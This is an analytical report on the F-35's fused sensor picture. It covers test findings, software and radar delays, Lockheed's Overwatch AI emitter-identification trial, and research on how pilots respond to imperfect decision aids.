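The best-known public example of an F-35 failing to identify a radar comes from Colonel Craig Andrle, the wing commander at Hill Air Force Base. His wing's F-35As deployed to Germany in February 2022 and patrolled NATO airspace near Ukraine. In a 2023 interview with Air & Space Forces Magazine, he described looking at an SA-20, NATO's name for a long-range Russian missile system. The pilots knew from intelligence that it was there, but the jet did not identify it as an SA-20. Andrle suggested that its operators might have been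 using a war reserve mode, a way of transmitting that a country avoids using in peacetime so that its enemies can't record it.

By his account, the jet detected and located the radar but failed to identify it. This fits the way the software works. Triangulation needs only the direction of a signal, but the software can't identify a system that isn't in the library, or a known system from a signal that nobody has recorded.

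The missing name could still have mattered a great deal, because the software calculates each threat ring from the library's entry for that threat. Without the name, a pilot who had the radar's correct position would not know how close it was safe to fly. These pilots also had intelligence on where to expect the system, but if it had moved overnight, they might have had to guess whether the unnamed radar was the same one.

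Andrle did not say how often this happened, or whether the jet showed the radar as unknown or identified it as a different system. Misidentification could be more dangerous, because a pilot who sees the name of a short-range system may fly into danger, while "unknown" gives the pilot a reason to stay away and ask questions. Andrle's account is more believable than most public praise because it didn't flatter the aircraft and, as a wing commander, he had access to his pilots' reports and classified recordings. But it is one example, and he was guessing about the cause.

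The evidence doesn't link this case to the laboratory's missing equipment. More generators would help engineers test the entries they have, but wouldn't reveal a mode that Russia had never used where anyone could record it.

### Testing in the air

The test office approved the start of the F-35's formal operational test on 3 December 2018, and the first formal open-air trial followed two days later. The test teams had been waiting for the final software, mission data and range instruments, and for inspections of a fuel tube that had caused a crash.

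DOT&E (2024), the office's main report on the test, counts 89 open-air mission trials, including some flown earlier in 2018. In the hardest of them, eight F-35s flew against ground defences and fighters over the Nevada desert. One group of four attacked the defences while the other bombed targets behind them. Transmitters on the ground imitated modern enemy radars.

The team wanted 24 valid trials of this mission, later settled for 20 and needed 25 attempts to get them. In 13 of the 20, maintenance problems forced it to fly three jets instead of four or to mix versions of the F-35. Fewer jets supply less evidence for the fused picture but also cause fewer duplicates in it, so a trial with three jets isn't simply easier or harder than the planned one.

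The team planned 16 trials against enemy aircraft and completed ten valid ones. Only one had an opponent with fifth-generation capabilities, meaning a modern stealth fighter or a stand-in for one. DOT&E concluded that the open-air trials allowed it to judge the F-35 in this role only against older types. Stealthy opponents would have been a much better test of fusion, since each sensor would have picked up less.

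### Missile warnings without mistakes

Testers could not fire real missiles at the pilots, so computers on the range simulated the missiles' flight. Another program then worked out whether an F-35's sensors would have detected each one. If so, it placed a simulated track on the pilot's display, and that track could also trigger the jet's automatic defences.

This program overstated what the sensors could do. According to DOT&E, it could create a radar track of a missile even when the pilot had put the radar on standby. It assumed that each sensor was searching its whole field of view even if the pilot had narrowed the search, and it tracked every missile it detected with perfect accuracy. The office thought the warnings were "very probably" much better than the jet could give in combat and that this sometimes gave the F-35 an advantage in fights. DOT&E could not calculate the size of this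 advantage, because that would require firing live missiles at an F-35.

The open-air trials couldn't show whether the finished software still gave the false missile warnings seen during development, or how pilots who had learned to doubt those warnings would behave.

### Ships, kneeboards and a missing comparison

In the trials against ships, the Navy did not give the testers the positions of the target ships and their escorts, or tell them which ships had their radars on. To find errors in the F-35s' fused picture, the analysts needed to compare it with what had really happened. Without this information, they couldn't do so accurately or fully explain the problems they observed.

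Trials of strike coordination also show the pilot as information manager. In this mission, a pilot finds targets over a wide area, keeps track of them and directs other aircraft to them. The F-35 lets the pilot mark a point or add it to a list of targets to shoot, but it has no single list of all the targets with the pilot's notes. DOT&E found that this added to a high workload and that pilots often kept the list by hand on their kneeboards. The software could place the objects on the map, but the pilot had to remember which ones the other aircraft had already bombed. There were only six of these trials, but more would not have changed the finding much because it concerns a missing function.

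The original test plan also included 18 trials comparing F-35s with F-16s and F/A-18s on the same attack missions. The final plan cut these to two demonstrations, which DOT&E said did not produce enough data for a reasonable comparison. Even 18 trials would not have separated the effect of fusion from that of stealth, but they would have provided a better baseline for judging fusion than the Red Flag kill ratio.

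### The long wait for the simulator

The remaining trials needed a simulator because the ranges could not reproduce the enemy that the F-35 was designed to fight. Smith (2018) explained in a Navy briefing, *Joint Simulation Environment*, that a significant share of the test could not take place on open-air ranges. The Joint Simulation Environment, which government engineers built at Patuxent River, would put pilots in realistic cockpits inside domes and surround them with simulated aircraft, ships and missile sites, including detailed models of 17 surface-to-air missile systems.

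The F-35 in this simulator was a model with its own versions of the radar, cameras, electronic warfare system and fusion software. Smith noted that this "F-35 In A Box" was the only part of the simulator that the government did not directly design and control. To trust a result about fusion, the testers had to show that the model made the same mistakes as a real jet. Otherwise fusion could always work in the simulator, as pilots at Hill complained it did in theirs.

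Checking the simulator's models took years. The open-air trials over Nevada ended in September 2019, and the last four at the sea range, all attacks on air defences, followed in July 2020. The simulator was still not ready in 2022. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2022, simulator trials made up 42 percent of all the mission trials the test required. In September 2023 the officials in charge accepted the simulator for the test, with limitations. It still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements, in the F-35 model, the surroundings and the models of other forces. The pilots then flew all 64 simulator trials within the month, according to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2023.

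DOT&E judged that the testers had done enough to compensate for these deficiencies. Outsiders have no good way to check that judgement, because the public can't examine all 65 as DOT&E's staff could. The speed of the last month isn't suspicious in itself, since simulated jets don't break down and a team can restart a mission in minutes.

The simulator was also limited by its software, which was the version the jets had used at the start of the formal test in 2018. DOT&E accepted this because later versions had added few new capabilities by the time of the trials. But a small change to an association rule can alter the fused picture even without adding a capability, and by 2023 the squadrons were flying with several years of such changes. The simulator results therefore describe the software that finished development better than the software pilots were using when the results came out.

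### What the February 2024 report discloses

The test office sent its combined report on operational and live-fire testing to the Pentagon's decision makers in February 2024, and they approved full-rate production in March. The report was classified, and the office's next annual report left out its results on effectiveness. A redacted copy of the classified report has since become public. It discloses a good deal about how the office tested the aircraft but very little about what the pilots saw.

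The clearest example is the pilots' opinions, which are blacked out. After the simulator trials, the testers asked pilots to rate, from 1 to 6, how well the jet kept them aware of the other F-35s in their group, of other friendly aircraft, and of enemy aircraft and ground forces. They also asked about combat identification, sorting targets and the accuracy of missile warnings. On another questionnaire, pilots rated their workload from 1 (nothing to do) to 7 (overloaded), with 4 as the best level. These are close to the questions anyone would want to ask about the fused picture.

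The redacted copy still shows the survey's response rate. In the simulator trials, pilots answered the questions about awareness and identification 337 times out of a possible 356, or 95 percent. But the same people may have answered many times. The report counts 124 pilots in the 31 trials of attacks on ground targets, exactly four per trial, so it seems to be counting seats filled. Some of the pilots were contractors. DOT&E also warned that the survey measured the pilots' perceptions, not the aircraft's performance. A pilot who never noticed a merged track would have no reason to give it a low score.

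Some uncensored captions also refer to one pilot's display at the start of a fight, a track marked with the presence of jamming, and an exchange of missiles between two aircraft. Another heading introduces a reconstruction of a failed attack on air defences. DOT&E's analysts evidently examined individual fights by looking at what was on the pilots' screens. This is the best available way to find out whether a wrong picture led to a wrong decision, but the censors have removed almost everything the analysts found.

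Faults in the mission software often disabled or degraded important systems in flight. Pilots could sometimes fix a fault by resetting the system, but the jet's health monitor did not record these resets. Reporting them by hand was laborious, and pilots varied widely in how often they did it. F-35A pilots reported 36 percent of the recorded failures that could stop a mission, while F-35C pilots reported 3 percent, although all versions of the jet used the same software.

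The twelvefold difference probably comes from what pilots chose to write down, since the Navy's software is unlikely to have been that much more reliable. This means nobody can calculate from these records how often the fused picture froze or disappeared. Squadrons had got used to some resetting, and the data engineers would use to judge the problem covered only part of it.

### Block 4 and the return of old faults

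The report's annex covers two later versions of the software, which test crews flew between April 2021 and June 2022. Each version had two to five trials per type of mission, and the team did not design them to give statistical results. The simulator was unavailable for these versions. The assessment of how well the mission systems worked was withheld from the published copy.

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2022 had already listed deficiencies in fusion, the radar, communications and the pilot's controls and displays, found in tests of the same two versions. Some of the new deficiencies across the aircraft were in functions that had worked before. So fusion still had problems after the improvement that pilots at Hill described in 2019, although "deficiencies in fusion" could mean anything from a rare duplicate to a serious fault.

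According to the annex, the cause was the programme's update process. The programme had planned to add capabilities and correct faults every six months, but DOT&E found that changes in one version often disrupted functions from earlier ones and that the process was "not working as intended". The programme abandoned one version before release. In February 2024, the month of the report, the test team stopped testing the next version because of two critical deficiencies and generally unstable software.

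This makes pilots' experience less valuable. The Hill pilots' rule about duplicates after a turn, for example, is useful only until an update changes how the software behaves. The squadron then has to relearn the software, and the official test of the new version may come later or not at all.

### Combat use

Combat can expose the software to enemy behavior that no test designer would think to include. But public accounts of combat come from governments that want to show success and keep the jet's methods secret, so they rarely describe what was on the pilot's display.

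Israel was the first country to use the F-35 in combat, which it announced in May 2018. US Marine F-35Bs bombed a target in Afghanistan that September, and Air Force F-35As struck a weapons store in Iraq the following April. These attacks show nothing about the fused picture, because the American jets were bombing fixed ground targets without serious opposition in the air and Israel revealed almost nothing about its missions.

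The Israeli air force said in 2022 that its F-35s had destroyed two Iranian drones the year before, and in November 2023 it released video of an F-35 destroying a cruise missile. These cases show only that the pilots had at least one track good enough to shoot at. Controllers using ground radar could have told them where to look, and in its announcements the air force did not mention any false tracks the pilots had to dismiss first.

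The attacks on Iran in June 2025 could reveal much more, because Iranian missile crews had every reason to use their radars in unfamiliar ways. Israeli F-35s took part throughout the 12-day war, and on 22 June American fighters, including F-35s, flew ahead of the B-2 bombers that struck nuclear sites. Israel reported losing no crewed aircraft, and US officials said that Iran's missile systems seemed not to have detected the American strike force. Good threat libraries and accurate threat rings could explain these results, but so could stealth, deception, and earlier Israeli strikes that had destroyed many of the radars. Neither government has said how many radars the jets failed to identify. F-35s also took part in the US raid on Caracas in January 2026, but the public account of that operation includes nothing about their pilots' displays.

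On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and Dutch F-35s shot some of them down. This is the most interesting case because the drones left physical evidence. An Italian radar plane and ground radars helped the Dutch pilots find the drones. Polish officials said three or four were destroyed. The share shot down doesn't measure the quality of the sensor picture, because commanders also have to consider which drones are worth a missile and where the debris will fall.

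The engagement showed that F-35s could track and hit small, slow drones with help from other sensors. DOT&E had been unable to assess the full sequence of a related task, cruise missile defense, in the air or in the simulator. Polish authorities recovered wreckage from more than a dozen places. The Dutch could compare those sites and the radar tracks with their jets' recordings to find drones that the F-35s missed, displayed twice or misidentified, but they have not published such a comparison.

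## 2023–2026: missing radars and a trained model that names targets

The American F-35s that fought over Iran in 2026 were older jets. Breaking Defense's *US poised to accept new F-35s without radars, sources say* (2026) reports that they used a set of computers and software called Technology Refresh 2, or TR-2. By then Lockheed Martin was building jets with the newer TR-3, but the services were keeping those for training.

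TR-3 consists of new main computers, a new memory system and new cockpit screens. Much of Block 4 depends on it, and it should relieve the shortage of memory and computing power that the test office warned about in 2016. In its first years, though, jets with TR-3 were less capable than jets with the hardware it was replacing.

### New computers, fewer functions

The F-35 first flew with the TR-3 hardware and software upgrades in January 2023 (Losey, 2023, *F-35 undergoes first test flight with TR-3 hardware, software upgrades*). Faults in both the hardware and the software then led the Pentagon to stop accepting new jets for about a year, and finished aircraft went into storage.

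To restart deliveries, the programme made a cut-down version of the software. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal 2025 chapter by the test office DOT&E, engineers disabled some combat functions that TR-2 jets already had, hoping to make the rest stable. The services began accepting jets with this software in July 2024. In *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*, Losey (2024) quoted General James Hecker, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe: "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over." By September the military had accepted 36 jets, and Losey (2024), in *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*, reported that the Pentagon was withholding $5 million on each until it could fly in combat.

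Hecker was right. By the end of September 2025 Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 TR-3 jets, and none of those delivered to the US services was combat-capable. DOT&E judged the newest TR-3 software unsuitable for operational testing, although it was only supposed to reproduce TR-2's functions on the new computers. Similarly, the radar began failing more often when Block 3i moved Block 2B's functions to new processors.

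Software for the older TR-2 jets wasn't doing much better. The programme had planned three builds of the last TR-2 version and needed at least 13. Developers first flew it in December 2021 and planned to release it in March 2023, but had still not done so 45 months after the first flight. In fiscal 2025, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something else. The most recent build was more stable, and full operational testing began in September 2025.

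These findings are better evidence about the update process than about the fused picture. DOT&E did not break the 17 reports down by system, and it could not assess how well the new version would work in combat. Records of pilots' in-flight resets were also still poor.

Training may lag too. The Air Force planned to open a new simulator at Nellis with up to 12 F-35 cockpits, which would start with the software model of the jet that testers used in 2023. Pilots there would practise on a fused picture several updates behind the one in their aircraft.

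Air Force officers have been much more positive about the jet's record in the war. In September 2026, Major General Brian Laidlaw told a conference that it had shown "without a doubt how well this airplane can perform in combat" (Military Times, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*, 2026). He and a colleague talked about spare parts, quick turnarounds and new weapons, but the article contains nothing about what pilots saw on their displays. The jets over Iran were TR-2 aircraft, so their success isn't evidence for TR-3 either.

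Programme officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that Lockheed Martin would begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* notes that this was three years late. There seems to have been no public announcement since then that the Pentagon has cleared TR-3 for combat.

### Ballast in the nose

The new jets are also supposed to carry a new radar, the APG-85, which isn't ready. Lockheed Martin can't fit the existing APG-81 in the meantime because its mounting is different. According to The Aviationist's *Reports Suggest F-35s Are Being Delivered Without Radar Amid APG-85 Delays* (2026), the bulkhead also holds the radar at the correct angle, and a different angle would greatly reduce its performance. Lockheed Martin therefore puts ballast in the nose to keep the jet balanced. Britain's first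 Tornado F.2 fighters likewise arrived in the 1980s with concrete in place of their radars.

The first F-35 with ballast made its acceptance flight in late February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Prepares to Accept F-35s Without Radars*. In June Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the programme, confirmed to a Senate committee that the Marine Corps had accepted six such F-35Bs, the version that can land vertically.

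Nobody has a firm date for when the radar problem will end. In March, anonymous sources told Breaking Defense that the new radar might be ready in 2027, but that more than a hundred jets could arrive without one if it was delayed further. The War Zone's *It's Official* reports that budget documents put the first production radars no earlier than April 2028. A mounting that fits either radar would probably be available only for jets due from about 2028. Northrop Grumman, which makes both radars, has since started low-rate production of the new one. The Pentagon announced in October 2026 that it would buy at least 850 more F-35s, according to SlashGear's *The US Military Is Getting 850 New F-35 Fighter Jets*. Foreign customers will keep getting the old radar for now, because the US has not cleared the new one for export.

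### Borrowing a wingman's radar

Without a radar, an F-35 can usually measure an aircraft's direction but not its distance. In the earlier example of a target 60 km away, the infrared sensor could place it to within 52 m sideways, but the radar supplied the range. The targeting camera can help with range, but only in the small area it is pointed at.

The jet can get the missing range from a wingman over MADL. Suppose a second F-35 flies 20 km to one side and measures its distance to the target to within 6 m. The first jet's software combines that distance with the direction measured from its own position, and only one point in front of the two jets fits both. With those errors, the software can calculate the first jet's range to the target to within about 18 m. Triangulation with two infrared sensors at the same spacing gave the range to within about 220 m. If the link works, the pilot of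 the jet without a radar may see a track almost as accurate as the wingman's.

If the link fails, the predicted range can quickly become wrong. Suppose the target is flying straight at the jet at 300 metres a second and, just after the last message, turns round and flies away at the same speed. The software still expects it to come closer, so ten seconds after the turn the predicted range is 6 km too short. The infrared sensor can't correct this, because the target is still in almost the same direction. The symbol stays on the screen, moving smoothly towards the jet. A good design would show the growing uncertainty about the range, but a busy pilot might not notice. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cited delay and enemy jamming as risks of relying on datalinks.

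A formation with fewer radars also has fewer choices about where to fly. To avoid the duplicates that the Hill pilots saw after a turn, one jet has to keep its radar on the threat. In a formation of four with one radar, the same jet always has to do this. When it turns for home, every track behind the formation loses its best source of range data. The War Zone adds that jets with radars would have to use them more when flying with jets that have none, which would make them easier to detect.

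Without a radar, the pilot also has a harder time checking a doubtful symbol. The wingman's screen is not an independent check, because the range on both screens probably came from the wingman's radar. Independent evidence would have to come from a third jet, the passive sensors, or a ship or radar plane on Link 16.

The radar's other main job is to jam enemy radars with narrow, powerful beams. A datalink cannot do this, so a jet without a radar is worse at protecting itself and others.

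Experts disagree on how much the missing radars matter. Pettyjohn called a jet without a radar "very near-sighted". Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, called it "still a very viable combat asset" if it flies alongside jets that have radars. She is at the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to the association that publishes Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two were mostly describing different battles. Penney's view fits a mixed formation with working links, while Pettyjohn was worried about China, which would try to break those links. Neither cited any tests. Masiello told the senators he didn't think he would count such jets as fully mission capable.

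For now the services will use these jets for training, so their main effect may be on pilots' habits. A pilot who learns in one will see target ranges that come from outside the jet, and won't learn how the F-35's radar behaves when a track goes wrong.

### Project Overwatch

The second change is a trained model that identifies emitters, meaning sources of radio signals such as radars. In a press release dated 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown an F-35 with such a model in a project called Overwatch. During a test from Nellis, the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and put its own combat identification on the pilot's display. The company says this was the first time a tactical AI model had done this in flight.

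This kind of ambiguity arises when a signal could come from more than one type of radar, perhaps a harmless one and one that guides missiles. A trained model learns from labelled examples which combinations of features go with which radar, instead of looking the signal up in the mission data file. Lockheed Martin has not said which features its model uses or what kind of model it is.

After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model on the new class within minutes and loaded it for the next flight, all in one mission planning cycle.

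The best independent account is *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) by Breaking Defense, which called Lockheed's release "sparse on details". Breaking Defense confirmed with a spokesperson that Lockheed had paid for the work itself, without a specific Air Force contract, and reported that the model was small enough to run on the jet's own computers. But the reporter also had to rely on the company for what happened in the air, and the release quotes a vice president and no pilot.

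Lockheed Martin claims that the model improved situation awareness and shortened pilots' decision times. Testers could measure both, for example by timing decisions with the model on and off, but the company published no figures. The test showed that a model can run on an F-35 and put an identification on the screen in flight, but not that seeing it helped pilots.

### The missing numbers

The release gives no error rates, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't tell a pilot how far to trust a warning. Suppose a jet detects 200 emitters, four of which are missile radars. The model recognises 95 percent of missile radars and mistakes 2 percent of other emitters for them. It gets about 98 percent of all emitters right, but on average it reports about four real missile radars and four false ones, so about half of its missile-radar warnings are wrong.

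The company also didn't give the number of flights or emitters, or say whether the emitters were real radars or the imitations on the Nellis ranges. A model could do very well on imitations from its training data and badly on real radars.

Secrecy explains some of this, but probably not all of it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent flew an experimental fighter, the X-62, using a classified infrared feed. The release reports eight flights and 27 intercepts. It omits the number of intercepts attempted, but it shows that the company can publish counts from a sensitive test.

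The most important unknown for a pilot is what the screen showed when the model and the existing fusion software disagreed. If the fusion software labels a radar as an air traffic radar and the model labels it as a missile radar, the designers could show both names and leave the choice to the pilot, who then has more information to manage. They could show only the more confident label, which hides the disagreement. Or they could treat the model as one more source and fuse the two answers.

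Fusing the two answers risks double counting, because both may rest on the same signal from the same antennas. In its release, Lockheed Martin calls the model's identification "independent" and says the capability is "integrated" into the fusion system, but doesn't explain how the two descriptions fit together.

### A signal neither has seen

The library and the model tend to fail in opposite ways when a radar transmits an unfamiliar signal. A library with narrow entries leaves the radar unidentified, as may have happened with the SA-20 near Ukraine.

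A model may do better, because it can weigh many features together. If a known radar changes its pulse interval but keeps other habits, the model might still recognise it where a library entry would reject it. The same flexibility can lead it to put a familiar name on something new. One common type of classifier gives every class it knows a score, then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With three radars, A, B and C, the rule is:

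confidence in A = e^(score A) / (e^(score A) + e^(score B) + e^(score C))

Only the differences between the scores matter, so a signal that fits A well and a signal that fits nothing can produce the same answer:

| Signal | Score A | Score B | Score C | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear recording of radar A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 94 percent |
| A radar the model has never met | −6 | −9 | −10 | 94 percent |

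The second signal matches every class poorly, and A is only the closest match. A pilot who sees "94 percent" cannot tell the two cases apart.

Engineers can reduce this problem by making the model answer "unknown" when its highest score is low. But they then have to choose a cut-off score, and that choice has the library's trade-off between leaving radars unnamed and naming them wrongly. Whether Overwatch can answer "unknown" is not public.

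A percentage from either system is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. If a model reports 90 percent confidence but is right 80 percent of the time, testers need about 100 identifications with known answers to have a good chance of noticing. These can't all be readings of the same radar, since those tend to be right or wrong together. Even a model that passes this check on peacetime recordings can be far too confident in a war, when the other side deliberately changes its signals.

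### Testing a model between flights

Lockheed Martin says it retrained the model in minutes. Breaking Defense reports that the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing at Eglin can take months to update mission data files for older aircraft but only hours for a growing number of systems. It doesn't say which group the F-35 is in. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the "minutes" cover only the training. Someone still has to collect the signal and identify its source, which may be the slowest part of either method.

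An error in that decision would also spread faster. If the labelling tool mislabels a new missile radar as a civilian one, the model learns the error in minutes, and every jet that loads the model carries it. A library can spread errors the same way, but it takes longer to produce, which gives more people a chance to object.

The two methods also need different tests before flight. Adding a library entry doesn't change the existing ones, so engineers mainly have to check for overlaps. Retraining a model usually changes the weights it uses for every class, so it can get worse at identifying an old radar while learning a new one. Engineers therefore have to retest it on every class it already covered.

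This is easy to automate for common radars with many recordings. The danger is in the rare ones, and engineers are likely to have the fewest recordings of the signals an enemy saves for war. Suppose they have only five recordings of one such signal, and retraining cuts the model's accuracy on it from 95 percent to 70. If each recording is an independent trial, the weakened model still has about a 17 percent chance of getting all five right, in which case the engineers would see nothing wrong.

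The test office found that functions that used to work still broke when the programme changed the jet's conventional software, even though the changes were made over years and with professional testers. If Overwatch's model changes between two flights on the same day, there is far less time to find such faults. But updating the model doesn't require a new version of all the jet's software, and engineers can reload the old weights if the new ones do badly.

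Nobody has said who would approve a retrained model. It could be the engineer who trained it, the laboratory that approves mission data files, or the squadron commander whose pilots will fly with it. The answer also matters for formations, because if two jets load models trained on different days, their pilots could see different names for the same radar. Each pilot would need to know that the models differ before they could resolve the disagreement by radio.

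Lockheed Martin said the results would inform "potential integration pathways", which is not a plan to put the model into service. No follow-up on Overwatch seems to have appeared since spring 2026.

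## The next cockpits: moving from a fused picture to machine advice

Project Overwatch identified a contact on an F-35 pilot's display and left the pilot to decide what to do about it. The next step is software that suggests what to do, such as which target to attack or which way to turn. Designers have reason to want it because they expect pilots of the next fighters to direct uncrewed aircraft as well as fight. F-35 pilots came to rely on a picture that a machine had made, which is some reason for optimism about machine advice. But that experience may be a poor guide, because advice can go wrong in different ways than a picture can.

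### Who calls the F-35 a precedent

At an Airbus defence summit in Manching, Bavaria, on 20 May 2026, someone asked a panel of pilots about becoming a kind of data manager. Stephan Leuthner, a Eurofighter Typhoon test pilot, replied that operational pilots would become mission managers, who turn data into tasks and assign them. According to iDNES.cz's *Testovací piloti popisují, jak se změní práce bojového pilota budoucnosti*, a Czech report of the discussion, he used to spend most of his time assessing the aircraft itself, but now mainly assesses how the cockpit presents data and how well a pilot copes with the amount. Leuthner knows first-hand how test pilots' work has changed, but he said he isn't an operational pilot, and his answer did not mention the F-35.

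His mission manager would also have a harder job than the F-35's information manager, who mostly decides what to believe and what to do with one jet. Suppose four uncrewed aircraft each need a decision once a minute, and each decision takes the pilot ten seconds. That would leave the pilot 20 seconds of every minute for the jet's own fight. In June 2026 a BAE Systems test pilot used a Eurofighter simulator to demonstrate early ideas for working with uncrewed aircraft. Janes quotes Chris Moon, who directs the Typhoon's future capabilities, on doing the same later with the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan want in service by 2035.

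Airbus had been working with France, Germany and Spain on a rival, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the fighter component of FCAS had collapsed by 12 June, and that Airbus was pursuing another aircraft with seven other German companies and a group of Spanish firms. Michael Schoellhorn, the head of Airbus's defence business, had already told Reuters that Europe should build the programme's "combat cloud" even if several different fighters used it. Spider's Web's *Koniec myśliwców, jakie znamy. Powstanie coś potężniejszego* (2026) describes this cloud as a network that links fighters, drones, sensors and command posts. The F-35 is a useful precedent for it, because the jet's developers spent years learning how shared tracks multiply errors.

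Jonathan Smith, who flew the F-22 and F-35B for the Royal Air Force and commanded Britain's F-35B test squadron, says in Aerospace Innovations' *GCAP* that the F-35 does its job very well but belongs to "a constrained epoch that we're now moving out of". He has used the fused picture himself, but he also works for Leonardo, which is developing GCAP's electronics, and he was arguing against buying more F-35s instead of GCAP. He discussed how threats will change but not how pilots check a track.

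GCAP's makers promise pilots a better picture. In September 2026, Analisi Difesa's *Al Consorzio G2E un contratto per i sensori del caccia* (2026) reported an 18-month contract for sensors and communications that would fuse enormous amounts of data and give pilots an information advantage. This resembles what Lockheed Martin promised in 2003, on a larger scale. People close to the British side of the programme told Aerospace Innovations that the GCAP aircraft may never have a date for its final capability, because engineers will keep changing it. That carries a risk seen on the F-35, where changes in one software version often broke functions from earlier ones and pilots had to relearn how the picture behaved.

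American pilots have no experience yet with their next cockpit, that of Boeing's F-47. *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft is due to fly in 2028. In *CCAs*, the commentator Osborn (2026) recalls a former Air Force chief scientist telling him years ago that pilots would one day operate drones from the cockpits of the F-22 and F-35. Osborn imagines the F-47 "quarterbacking" an attack, with AI helping to match sensors to weapons, which would be advice or something close to it. His evidence is that an experimental drone once exchanged information in flight with an F-22 and an F-35, which shows that the radio link worked.

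Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, has gone further than a simulator. In September, Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flown two new AI algorithms on the jet, one of them developed with Thales. The company speaks of "controlled and supervised AI" to serve the crew. But Satam (2026) points out in *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* that the company did not disclose what either algorithm does, so outsiders cannot tell whether they improve the picture or suggest actions.

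None of these people offered evidence that habits learned with tracks will carry over to advice. Psychologists have studied the difference for decades, mostly outside fighter cockpits.

### Where advice begins

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. When choosing an action, for example, software might list several options, recommend one, or act unless the person objects. Parasuraman and his colleagues consider these choices important because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

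For the decisions a fighter pilot makes about flying and shooting, the stages look like this:

| Stage | F-35 today | With an advising assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software points the sensors | Software points the sensors |
| Analysing it | Software forms tracks, names them and draws threat rings | Software forms tracks, names them and draws threat rings |
| Choosing an action | Pilot | Software proposes, pilot accepts or refuses |
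| Carrying it out | Pilot | Pilot |

The table simplifies the F-35 a little. Its software goes through all four stages by itself when it decides to point the radar at a new contact and does so, though only for the radar. The jet's automatic defences can also respond to a missile without waiting for the pilot. The pilot still decides where to fly and whom to attack. The planners Lockheed Martin wanted in 2003, which would have proposed routes and positions, belong in the assistant's column.

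The rules-of-engagement assistant is harder to classify. On paper it only analyses information. It reports that a track meets a standard of identification set by the pilot, but doesn't choose a target or when to fire. However, a pilot who has made that standard the last condition for shooting may treat the report as permission, and in a fast fight permission can feel like an instruction. Watching how pilots respond would settle the question better than debating definitions. If they usually check something else after the report, such as what lies behind the target, they are using it as information. If they fire within a second or two every time, they have in effect left the choice to the software.

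Threat rings are similar but weaker. Most pilots will want to stay outside a ring, but they can decide to cross its edge for a minute to reach an important target. A route planner that never crosses a ring would take that decision away from them.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

The experiment closest to this question concerned ice, which can stall an aircraft's wing or tail and cause a sudden loss of control. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tail stall by raising it, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the stall can make things worse by responding quickly.

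Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches, all involving icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which shows the situation, and nine had a command display, which shows what to do. The researchers also varied whether the aid was right, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

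The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were right, but pilots given wrong information handled the icing worse than those with no aid. Wrong information impaired performance most among pilots using the command display and pilots in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

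The F-35's fused picture is a kind of status display, so the icing study's result is mildly reassuring about the current design. It also suggests that a wrong picture can leave pilots worse off than no software picture, which fits the years when test pilots switched off sensors to get rid of extra tracks. But the study had only nine pilots per group, and an icing aid deals with one hazard at a time, while a fighter pilot may have 30 tracks on the screen and an enemy trying to make some of them wrong.

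Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled experiments on diagnostic aids, which help people judge whether something is present or what it is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on their work, gives about 75 percent as the reliability an aid needs to be worth having. Below that, people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better to ignore it. With a very reliable aid, they depend on it too little, doing better than they would alone but worse than if they had simply followed it.

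An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a pilot working alone identifies 80 of 100 contacts correctly, and follows an aid on a random half of them. If the aid is right 95 percent of the time, the pilot's score rises to 87.5, though always following the aid would have raised it to 95. If the aid is right only 70 percent of the time, the score falls to 75, and ignoring the aid would have kept it at 80. The aid breaks even at 80 percent, the pilot's own accuracy, so the threshold for an expert in a good position may be well above the average from experiments.

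The threshold is also hard to apply to rare targets. The model in the earlier 200-emitter example was far above it, yet half of its missile-radar warnings were false.

In 2014 four researchers published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each one, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared that with how well people performed. A correlation of +1 means that people always did better with more automation, −1 means that they always did worse, and 0 means that there was no pattern. The averages were as follows:

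| What the researchers compared with the degree of automation | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

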